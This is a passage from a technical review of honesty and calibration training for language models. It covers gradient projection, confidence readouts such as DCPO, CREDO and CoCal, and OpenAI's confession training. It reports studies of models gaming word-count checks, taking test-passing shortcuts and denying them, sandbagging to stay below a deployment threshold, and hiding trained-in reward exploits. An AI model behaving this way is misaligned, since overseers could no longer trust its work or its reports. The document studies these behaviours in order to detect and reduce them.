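Fang and colleagues also tested each part alone. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from reward models.

| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mathematics accuracy | Answer length (tokens) |
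|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on combined rewards | 5.107 | 6.411 | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 | 66.04% | 2,400 |
| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 | 66.15% | 2,448 |
| Balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 65.46% | 2,457 |
| Both (ORPG) | 5.589 | 6.904 | 66.66% | 2,554 |

On helpfulness and harmlessness, the projection-only runs recorded no conflicts, so PCGrad never changed a gradient and the small difference from the plain sum is noise. Balancing produced nearly all of the gain. Conflicts did appear late in the full ORPG runs, with projection applied to 6.5% of updates, and in those runs projection added 0.026 and 0.045 points. The reported variation between ORPG runs is about a hundredth of the variation between plain-sum runs. That is surprising for models trained independently, and it makes such small gains hard to judge.

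In mathematics, ORPG beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 points, but the plain sum of separate gradients already beat GRPO by 5.4. These runs compared lengths only among correct answers, so a wrong answer could never earn reward for being short. This probably explains much of the difference. Projection added 0.1 points to the plain sum and 1.2 points when combined with balancing.

A related method also projects gradients in order of priority. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and explain terms from product pages. The model scored 10.5 points higher on completeness and 2.9 points higher on accuracy than with GRPO. They also smoothed the rewards and limited how far any objective could dominate an update, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from projection.

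### The case for tuning the weights instead

If projection is a weighted sum with changing weights, a developer might do as well with well-chosen fixed weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, using translation from English into two languages at once. They trained models with different fixed mixes of the two languages and plotted the best trade-offs as a curve. MGDA, PCGrad and several similar methods all matched that curve but did not beat it. In most runs, the weights these methods implied barely changed, so the methods were in effect using a fixed mix.

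This result would be inevitable in a convex problem, where every local optimum is a global one, because some weighting of the two objectives reaches any point on the Pareto front and no method can do better. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so whether the result holds there is an empirical question.

Xin and colleagues blame poor tuning for many reported gains. Trying three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed, so repeating a experiment with different seeds is not enough to show that a new method is better. This is a reason for caution about both 2026 comparisons. Chen and colleagues varied the weights, which answers part of the criticism, but they also tuned CAGrad's c for each model family. Fang and colleagues gave the plain sum equal weights throughout.

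Kurin and colleagues extend the criticism to reinforcement learning, though not to language models. They trained simulated robots on 10 and 50 manipulation tasks with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns to predict future reward as well as to act. Once they had stabilised training, partly by normalising the rewards better, no specialised method significantly beat the plain sum, although earlier work had reported a clear advantage for PCGrad. On 50 tasks, a plain-sum run took about 15 hours and a PCGrad run took over a week. With only two objectives, PCGrad would add far less time.

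PCGrad and a weighted sum also stop training at different points. When the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero, so training stops at the first such point it reaches. With a weighted sum, training continues until the trade-off matches the chosen weights. The weighted sum therefore gives more control to a developer who has decided how many wrong answers a right one is worth.

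The angle between the gradients also affects how much PCGrad can help. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) studies preference training in models that both interpret and generate images. The gradients there were nearly perpendicular, so PCGrad had almost nothing to remove and matched ordinary joint training. Lu and Jiang measured similarly weak conflicts in the comparison of nine algorithms described earlier, which may be why methods that use gradients did no better there.

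### Noise, cost and Adam

In reinforcement learning, each gradient comes from a limited sample of answers, so even the sign of the inner product can be wrong. Suppose the true cosine is +0.05 and measurements vary between batches with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured cosine will then be negative in about 16% of batches, and PCGrad will project in those batches even though the true gradients do not conflict.

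Noise also weakens projection when the conflict is real. If random noise makes up 90% of the squared length of the measured task gradient, projecting that gradient's direction out of the honesty gradient removes only about a tenth of the true conflict on average. Larger batches help, as does a reference gradient from a separate, trusted dataset.

PCGrad, CAGrad and ORPG need one backward pass (the calculation that produces a gradient) for each objective, plus memory to hold the results. In Xin and colleagues' translation runs, this slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using the same extra computation for a larger model improved translation for both languages. In language-model training, generating answers takes up part of each step. This reduces the relative slowdown, but not by much in Fang and colleagues' mathematics runs, where updating the model took 474 of the 789 seconds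 per step and generation took 211.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, can undo a projection by rescaling each parameter's step. For example, a projected honesty gradient of (1, −1) is perpendicular to a task gradient of (1, 1), but if Adam makes the second parameter's step four times as large, the honesty step becomes (1, −4), which harms the task.

Momentum adds a second problem for PCGrad and OGPSA because it carries over past projected gradients, which were perpendicular to past task gradients and not to the current one. NSPO avoids this because its permitted directions never change, but Adam's rescaling can still push an update outside them. Projecting Adam's step instead of the raw gradient restores the first-order property, but only that. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies PCGrad to two rewards for tool-using agents, warns that projection does not guarantee steady improvement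 with finite steps, regularisation or sampled gradients.

### When the reward pays for bluffing

Projection assumes that both gradients are worth following. Suppose the first parameter in the opening example controls how often the model bluffs, and bluffing raises the task reward. The plain sum, (0, 1), leaves bluffing unchanged because the two gradients cancel on that parameter. PCGrad's update, (0.5, 1.5), makes bluffing more common. Protecting the task gradient gives (1, 1), so bluffing grows as fast as it would under the task reward alone, because the projection removes the part of the honesty gradient that opposed the task gradient.

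The temporary dips in honesty that Bottman and Oblomkov reported seem better suited to projection, because they came from shared parameters. But the same reward pushed in opposite directions on working and buggy programs, so computing one gradient per reward would miss the conflict. The developer would need a separate gradient for each kind of program.

### From safety refusals to honesty

A literature search found no direct test of how projection affects calibration, and none of the experiments above trained a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge. Ma and colleagues prove that a conflict exists which projection might reduce, but they address it by separating the outputs instead. The case for using projection in honesty training is therefore inferred from results on safety refusal and helpfulness.

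The inference has a weakness for NSPO. Harmful requests differ from mathematics problems, so a safety update can rely on directions that mathematics doesn't use, but calibration has to change what a model says about the same problems it solves. If the recorded examples include mathematics answers whose stated confidence is too high, NSPO will protect the overconfidence along with the mathematics. Recording only the solutions would let training change the stated confidence, if enough unused directions remain.

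OGPSA does not have this problem, because it protects a loss rather than the responses. A developer could reverse its roles by training on the task reward and using a calibration loss on a small trusted dataset as the reference. The protection would last only if the developer refreshed the reference gradient often.

When the honesty objective is a Brier penalty, PCGrad has a different risk, which is that it can weight the penalty heavily enough to reward deliberate failure on hard questions. As explained earlier, a fixed weight above 1 can have this effect. Suppose the honesty gradient is half as long as the task gradient and their cosine is −0.5. PCGrad then implicitly gives honesty a weight of 2 and the task a weight of 1.25, so the penalty's effective weight relative to the task is 1.6. The training log should therefore include the implied weights.

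A fair test of projection would first train models with a weighted sum at several penalty weights up to 1, tuning the learning rate for each, and plot accuracy against calibration. Projection is worth the extra computation only if it reaches a point beyond that curve with the same total computation.

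## Giving confidence its own output and its own loss

Projection deals with interference after training has calculated both gradients. Another approach is to keep honesty training away from the task to begin with, by giving confidence its own output, its own loss or even its own weights. From least to most separate, the designs are:

| Design | Where the confidence comes from | What trains it | Weights shared with the task |
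|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, as in RLCR | A number the model writes | One reward for the whole output | All |
| Separate segment | A number the model writes after its answer | A reward for that number alone | All |
| Readout | The probabilities of two reserved tokens | Direct regression | All |
| Separate network | The model's internal activations | Direct regression | None |

### A confidence segment with its own reward

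Ma and colleagues call their method decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). It changes GRPO as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The answer earns the usual task reward.
3. The confidence loses reward in proportion to its distance from a target. The target is halfway between the answer's own reward and the accuracy of its rollout group.
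4. The algorithm calculates one set of advantages from the answer rewards and another from the confidence rewards.
5. The answer's tokens receive only the first advantage, and the confidence tokens receive only the second.

In a group of eight answers with three right, the accuracy is 0.375, so the confidence target is 0.69 for a right answer and 0.19 for a wrong one. If a wrong answer is followed by a stated confidence of 0.2, that confidence is almost exactly on target, so training makes the answer less likely but the number after it more likely. A combined reward would give both the same advantage, so training would push them in the same direction.

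On Qwen3-8B, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over five mathematics sets. RLCR had a similar ECE (0.139) but lower accuracy (56.5%), so DCPO's gain over RLCR was mainly in accuracy. The pattern was the same on Qwen3-14B. On three code sets, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy (51.5% against 51.4%) and lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

Without the separate advantages, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. The drop in accuracy is consistent with a gradient conflict. But combining the rewards can't explain all of the rise in ECE, because RLCR also combines them and did much better.

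DCPO's confidence reward also has a flaw, because it uses absolute error. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a large group, the confidence targets are 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. Reporting 0.2 gives the smallest average absolute error, because 60% of the answers are wrong. With squared error, the best report would be 0.4, the true chance. If the model has a 60% chance instead, the best report under DCPO is 0.8. The reward therefore favours confidence that is too low when the model is usually wrong and too high when it is usually right. Ma and colleagues' proof that the best confidence equals the model's accuracy doesn't cover this reward, because it assumes a proper scoring rule and absolute error isn't one.

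### Separate tokens still share weights

DCPO controls which tokens each reward applies to, but not which weights an update can change. The same network produces the answer and the confidence number, so the gradient from the confidence tokens also changes weights that the model uses to solve problems. That gradient can therefore still conflict with the gradient from the answer tokens.

DCPO does prevent an answer from gaining or losing reward because of the confidence number after it. In the gradient-conflict theorem described earlier, a model lowers its average confidence by giving its most confident answers less often. DCPO removes the direct incentive to do that, but an update to the confidence tokens can still change the answers as a side effect. The paper's argument that confidence training doesn't affect the answers assumes that answers and confidence are optimized independently, which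 isn't true when they share weights.

One of the paper's tests may show such side effects. Ma and colleagues varied the mix of group accuracy and individual correctness in the target. This mix directly affects only the confidence reward, yet accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%, though chance could also produce that difference.

Three other groups have rerun DCPO on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems: Fan and colleagues; Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*; and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged over the five to eight mathematics sets each group used. Every model had to state its confidence.

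| Source | Task reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Ni and colleagues | 60.2%, 0.339 | 53.9%, 0.105 | 58.8%, 0.139 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |

DCPO was at least as accurate as task-only training in three of the four comparisons and 1.4 points less accurate in the fourth. (Ni and colleagues report a gap of 5.0 points, but they compare DCPO with a task-only model that did not have to state a confidence.) DCPO was also more accurate than RLCR in three of the four. Its calibration was better than RLCR's in only two, and in Fan and colleagues' runs it was no better than that of task-only training. A separate segment seems to protect accuracy better than a combined reward, but it doesn't reliably improve calibration.

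### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues argue that the problem lies in asking the model to write a number at all. They give two reasons.

One is that a sampled number adds random error. If the numbers a model writes after a given answer have mean q̄ and variance v, their expected squared distance from a target t is

(q̄ − t)² + v.

If a model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half after the same text, the variance adds 0.04 to its error, whatever the target is. The model can avoid this added error by always writing the same number after the same text. It could still use many different numbers for different answers, but the models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO showed only as much variety as choosing evenly among fewer than ten numbers.

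The other reason is that training can't differentiate through a sampled number. If the target is 0.4 and the model writes 0.9, the reward shows only that 0.9 scored badly. It carries no information about 0.4 unless another answer in the group gave that number.

Their method, CREDO, replaces the number with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After its answer, the model writes a short analysis of what could be wrong. The program then reads the confidence from the probabilities of the two tokens:

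c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

If the high token has probability 0.6 and the low token 0.2, the confidence c is 0.75. Training minimises (c − t)², where t is the same mixture of individual and group accuracy as in DCPO. Because c varies smoothly with the model's weights, training can follow the exact gradient of this loss. Policy gradients still train the answer and the analysis, each with its own advantage.

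CREDO also uses the confidence to decide which answers to learn from. It gives an answer more weight if the result was surprising, for example if the answer was wrong but had high confidence.

The table shows averages over three training runs of Qwen3-8B, tested on seven mathematics sets and four code sets.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
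| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO's calibration carried over to a new domain better than that of the other methods. When Fan and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on code, CREDO had an ECE of 0.138, compared with 0.228 for RLCR and 0.330 for DCPO. Accuracy was about equal.

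Ablations with a single seed show where the gains come from:

| Variant | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Code: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 61.4% | 0.052 |
| No extra weight for surprising results | 72.1% | 0.122 | 57.2% | 0.051 |
| Two tokens, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 58.8% | 0.187 |
| Regression on the average of the digit probabilities | 67.6% | 0.251 | 58.7% | 0.180 |

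Good calibration needed both the reserved tokens and the regression. The last row counts against the second argument, since that variant also had a direct gradient and still calibrated badly. The first argument has better support. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the digit probabilities of already trained models instead of sampling a number, AUROC improved for every method. For DCPO on code, it rose from 0.776 to 0.849, practically the same as CREDO's.

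The accuracy gain came mostly from the extra weight for surprising results. Without that extra weight, CREDO scored 72.1% on mathematics, close to GRPO's 71.7% and DCPO's 71.5% with the same seed. The gain is also sensitive to the weight on the calibration loss. Accuracy was 75.3% at the chosen weight of 0.03, but 71.5% at 0.01 and 70.8% at 0.05. There is no obvious reason for such a sharp peak, so part of the lead may come from picking the best setting. The calibration result is more robust, with an ECE between 0.089 and 0.123 at every positive weight tested.

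Fan and colleagues write that a better reward can't remove the drawbacks of writing confidence as a number, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can make the numbers less coarse. Their reward, CARE, compares each answer's confidence with a cutoff calculated from answers to many other questions, and adds a bonus for using varied numbers. On mathematics, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with CARE could answer up to 42.4% of questions while keeping errors among those answers to at most 5%, compared with 0.8% for RLCR.

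CREDO has a separate loss but, like DCPO, no separate weights, so interference is still possible even though accuracy did not fall in these runs.

### Habits from before training

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled confidence scores from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the models gave wrong answers the same few high scores as right ones.

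They prove that this habit slows learning. Suppose a model can write various numbers cᵢ with probabilities πᵢ. Each number has an expected reward uᵢ, and the average reward is J. The gradient on the model's preference for cᵢ is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

so a number the model rarely writes gets a weak push, however good it is. Suppose the model's true chance of being right is 40%, and it can write either 0.9 or 0.4. With a Brier reward, the push towards 0.4 is about 25 times weaker if the model writes 0.4 only 1% of the time than if it writes it half the time. A number with a probability of 1% would appear in only about 8% of groups of eight.

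In Wang and colleagues' RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, the number of distinct confidence values per question stayed low throughout training. Training still raised AUROC on the mathematics sets from 0.72 to 0.82. But confidence responded too little to difficulty. On MinervaMath, which is harder than MATH-500, accuracy was 39.1% lower, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

A separate segment doesn't solve this, because DCPO also learns from sampled numbers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples with a wide range of confidences before applying DCPO, DCPO's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.85, and its ECE on eight datasets outside mathematics fell from 0.324 to 0.173. Accuracy did not fall in either case.

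CREDO doesn't depend on which numbers the model samples, but its gradient can also become very small. The gradient contains the factor c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and only about 0.01 at 0.99. If the readout starts with confidence near 1 on everything, its early updates will be small.

### Confidence in separate weights

A separate network can estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. If the confidence loss trains only that network, it has no gradient on the model's weights, so it can't interfere with the task. The resulting confidence estimates still need to be tested for accuracy.

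In an early experiment, Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier on the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens from a finished GRPO model. It had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575, both worse than the model's plain token probabilities (0.248 and 0.749). They conclude that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations, but the classifier's inputs did not include those representations. Ni and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of a GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B, and it had an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872 on the same five mathematics sets.

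Their main method, CoCal, learns from the answers that GRPO produces anyway:

1. GRPO trains the model on the task reward as usual, and the program saves the final-layer activations for each answer together with the checker's verdict.
2. For each answer, the program joins the activations at the last token to the average over all tokens.
3. A four-layer network learns to predict the verdict from these numbers by squared error, going through the answers in the order the model wrote them.

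CoCal reached an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, and the model kept GRPO's 63.8% accuracy. The network trained in 15 seconds and added 0.2 milliseconds per answer. Training a classifier afterwards required sampling new answers, which took 14 hours on one GPU. Agreement among ten sampled answers ranked answers slightly better than CoCal did (AUROC 0.904), but its ECE was higher (0.129) and it took almost nine times as long as generating a single answer.

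CoCal's lead was larger on factual questions, which neither the model nor the network had trained on. Its AUROC there was 0.726, compared with 0.667 for the classifier trained afterwards, 0.666 for RLCR and 0.624 for DCPO. Ni and colleagues suggest that CoCal benefits from training on the model's early mistakes, which become rarer later.

Other comparisons are less favourable to separate networks. Fan and colleagues added a separate confidence head to a GRPO model. On mathematics it came close to CREDO, with an ECE of 0.106 against 0.094, but on code the gap was wider (0.125 against 0.052). Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested a separately fine-tuned classifier that judges the model's answers. The table gives the share of questions the system could answer with at most 5% errors:

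| Training and test questions | Separate classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics, tested on mathematics | 33.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 14.2% | 34.7% |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested elsewhere | 6.0% | 12.3% |

The classifier did better only on mathematics, and it doubled the cost of running the system. Separate weights protect task performance, but the confidence estimates they produce aren't necessarily better than those the model could state itself.

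Some methods combine a frozen model with a more capable confidence estimator. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) adds small matrices to every linear layer, plus a linear head that predicts confidence from the last token of the question. Training changes only these additions, so the model still gives its original answers as long as the system switches the added matrices off when generating them.

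A separate estimator can also become outdated if the model is trained further. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained such estimators on early checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Marin models and tested them on later ones. On questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not, the older estimators were consistently worse than estimators trained on the later checkpoints, even when they did equally well over all questions. An estimator can score well overall by recognising which questions are generally hard, without detecting which ones the current model can answer.

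This complicates one of CoCal's results. Ni and colleagues trained the confidence network on answers from one training stage and tested it on the model from another, and AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893. But they measured AUROC over all questions, most of which probably did not change from wrong to right between stages. A developer who continues training the model should retrain the confidence network too, preferably on answers from several checkpoints, which helped in the experiments on Olmo and Marin.

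### Making use of the number

A calibrated confidence value helps users only if the system shows it to them or acts on it. DCPO rewards the answer's tokens only for correctness, so the model has no incentive to word a doubtful answer more cautiously. It can write "the answer is clearly 12" and then state a confidence of 0.2. With CoCal, the confidence value isn't part of the model's output, and Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own stated confidence does not improve. These experiments scored the answers and the confidence values, but not how certain the prose sounded.

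The simplest way to use the confidence number is the cutoff rule from the section on abstention. Below the cutoff, the system can say "I don't know" or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. When Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident half of the mathematics answers, accuracy was 98.6% with CREDO, 95.8% with DCPO and 95.2% with RLCR. On code, accuracy was 88.5%, 86.3% and 80.9%, respectively.

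Coarse confidence scores limit this kind of control. On the code questions, DCPO gave its highest score to about half of all answers, so no cutoff could select only the best quarter. CREDO's scores allowed 932 cutoffs on these questions, compared with 10 for DCPO.

A developer who can read the model's activations and build such a cutoff into the product should probably try a separate network first. It can't lower the model's accuracy and is easy to discard if it works badly. CREDO needs access to token probabilities and changes the training run, but it has the best calibration results among the methods that share weights. If the confidence has to appear as ordinary text, DCPO is an option. It would be better to use squared error instead of absolute error, and to check first that the starting model uses a reasonable range of confidence numbers.

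If users see only prose, the system also has to turn the confidence score into words. It could put "I'm not sure about this" before any answer scored below 0.6, but the answer may still contain a confident argument for a wrong result. The developer would need to test whether readers trust the warning or the argument.

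## Rewarding a separate report on the model's own conduct

A user can learn from a confidence score that an answer may be wrong, but not that the model cheated to pass its tests. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

Confession training, which Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI developed in 2025, rewards a model for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI describes four steps:

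1. The model answers a request, and the answer earns its usual reward for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The report lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. This score trains only the report.

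The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that confession training made up 25% of cases. In those cases, the model still did the task, but its reward depended on its report instead of its answer. The judge doesn't need a label showing whether the answer broke a rule. Barak and colleagues therefore hope to use confessions in all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning environments, so that models don't learn to confess only when a situation looks like a safety test.

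### What each reward encourages

Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming problem where a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a shortcut that games the tests has a 50% chance. Suppose the confession judge always accepts an honest report and accepts a false denial half the time. The table compares confession training with a single reward that removes the task point whenever the model admits a shortcut.

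| What the model does | Single reward | Confession training: task reward | Confession training: report reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem, reports honestly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Takes the shortcut, admits it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Takes the shortcut, denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the single reward, the model gets the most reward by cheating and denying it. Under confession training, the model gets a reward of 1 for a shortcut that succeeds on the task and another 1 for admitting it. This gives the model a reason to report the shortcut but no new reason to avoid it.

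Keeping the report's score out of the answer's reward also matters. Barak and colleagues expect the most blatant cheating to be the easiest to confess convincingly, because the model can show exactly what it did. If the report's score counted toward the answer's reward, a model might score higher by cheating obviously than by making a genuine attempt whose flaws are hard to describe.

A developer who learns of a shortcut from a confession will want to train it away. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them for this purpose. Penalising answers for what the confessions admit brings back the single reward in the table, even if the penalty comes in a later round of training.

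### When the truth is the easiest report

The confession judge, like the task's checker, can make mistakes. True reports earn more reward on average than false ones as long as the judge accepts them more often. In the example, a true report needs more than a 50% chance of acceptance. This is the same rule given earlier for bluffing, and the bluff here is a false denial.

Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect true reports to earn more reward than false ones. A model that knowingly cheated can easily supply evidence of it, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault.

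Both reasons are weaker when a fault is hard to notice and hard to explain. Suppose the judge spots an unreported fault 1% of the time, but wrongly rejects a true explanation of it 5% of the time. A report that omits the fault then scores 0.99 on average, and one that explains it scores 0.95. A model could list several trivial faults, omit the serious one and still get a high score. Giving the judge more computing time would help if it caught more omissions as a result. A bonus for admitting serious faults might also help, provided the judge can recognise a true admission.

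OpenAI tested the assumption with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

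This supports the assumption for a fault that is easy to point out and check. The experiment didn't include a comparison run with the same task training but without confession training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding confessions.

### Results on GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its leading models in 2025, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Some were questions likely to produce made-up facts, and one impossible programming task asked for a script that runs in practically no time. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

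That figure is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaves in half its responses, 4.4% means that it hides about 9% of its violations. If it misbehaves in a tenth of them, it hides 44%. The share of violations that the model confesses is therefore more informative. It was at least half in 11 of the 12 evaluations, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article also breaks down the results of the five evaluations that tested for made-up facts:

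| | Model confessed to making something up | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained made-up facts | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to making up facts in 93% of the answers that contained made-up facts and in 21% of those that didn't. A system that acted on every confession would flag half of all answers, and about a fifth of those flags would be false alarms. The four shares add up to only 95.3%. If all the missing cases were answers with made-up facts that the model didn't confess to, the confession rate would be 84%.

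OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can't directly fix this, because a model can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training, using a newer, slightly improved run. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, training made it less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had done so, and more likely to state that the misbehaviour had made it fail an objective.

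Confessions apparently got worse on one test, which checked for sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below that threshold.

Barak and colleagues also had a second model check confessions for signs of particular behaviour. In many cases, this monitor did worse with the confession than with the first model's written reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Some of the tests looked for the influence of a hint or bias, which a report on broken instructions may not cover. A confession also answers only the questions the developer thought to ask. But confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could remain useful if written reasoning becomes harder to follow.

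There is less evidence on task performance. OpenAI trained a control model the same way but without confessions, but its announcement gives no task scores for either model. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues still described testing confessions at a larger scale as future work.

### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, who studies honesty training at Anthropic, argues that it is hard to tell whether confession training is meaningfully better than prompting a model to confess. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and nothing in the training tasks or tests clearly encouraged false confessions. He suspects that the training made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest.

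The before-and-after comparison is consistent with this, since the main change was from uncertainty to a definite admission. The OpenAI team also examined the untrained model's errors and found no deliberate omissions.

The team replies that the model did not just learn to score well with the training judge. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, and a different judge checked whether each confession mentioned the specific misbehaviour. But the training judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and a longer confession is more likely to mention the right fault. False confessions also rose slightly on some tests, as they would if the model had become more likely to admit faults, whether or not it had committed them.

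The two sides also disagree about what would have happened in the word-count experiment without confession training. The OpenAI team expects that confessions would not have improved. Marks expects that they would not have become worse, and might have improved, as the model learned to cheat. The missing comparison run would help settle this.

A better test of honesty starts with a model that lies when asked about its conduct. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The baseline model lied and scored an F1 of 0, while the fine-tuned models reached 0.98. F1 combines the share of real cases a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The fine-tuned models also revealed 28–100% of the details of their objectives.

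Li et al. also trained the models to give false answers half the time before admitting the mistake. According to Marks, training only the admissions had almost no effect, because the models already admitted their mistakes honestly. Confession training should therefore include situations in which the model would otherwise lie, which a developer can find by asking the model for confessions before training.

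It is also unclear whether honesty needs its own output. Marks and his colleagues trained models to report honestly on their own answers, which raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five tests, three of which used models that had been trained to lie. They also found that training the model to be honest only inside a specially marked block of text worked no better than training its ordinary answers to be honest and adding the block only at test time.

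### A small replication

An independent replication used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on the same kind of word-count task, with separate rewards for the answer and the confession. A 4-billion-parameter model judged the answers. Over 100 steps, the confessions became more honest, but most answers still broke the word limits.

The replication differs from OpenAI's experiment in two important ways. First, the model didn't discover the false word counts by itself, so the prompt asked it to put a count after each sentence. It usually copied the requested number even before training, perhaps out of confusion. Second, a program scored the confessions by counting the words, so the experiment doesn't show whether honesty is the best strategy against a judge that can be fooled. Each checkpoint was tested on only 64 answers, so the margin of error is up to 12 percentage points.

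The model's confessions stayed honest under moderate pressure, such as when the system prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failed answers would count against the model's score. But when the prompt told the model to claim full compliance whatever the truth, only about 3% of its confessions about failed answers were honest, and more confession training did not help.

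A company that builds a product on such a model could therefore switch off honest confessions with one sentence in its system prompt. Training didn't include instructions like this, so it's not yet known whether including them would make confessions robust.

The replication also supports OpenAI's explanation of missed confessions. Most of the false reports disappeared when the confession prompt made untrained models number every word, so the models had mainly failed to check their work. A developer can try this kind of prompt before training a model.

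### Keeping the report in separate weights

The same network writes the answer and the confession. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model can draw on its earlier internal activations, including reasoning it never wrote down. But sharing a network also means confession training can change how the model does the task, as with the separate confidence segments in the previous section.

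*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a set of added matrices that is off while the model answers and on only for the review. The system then deletes the review from the conversation, so it can't affect later answers either.

A stronger model wrote tasks designed to tempt the original model to misbehave, then reviewed each response, knowing what the temptation was. The adapter learned to produce these reviews, each ending in "pass" or "fail".

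They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward and to deny doing so. Half the test responses showed this behaviour.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

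The GPT-5 results lack this kind of test because the model denied everything before training. Ordinary Llama did much worse, which suggests that the adapter drew on what only the exploiting model knew about the invented flaws. Average accuracy was still 96% when Dietz and colleagues trained the adapter on the exploiting model's own responses and left out all topics related to reward exploitation.

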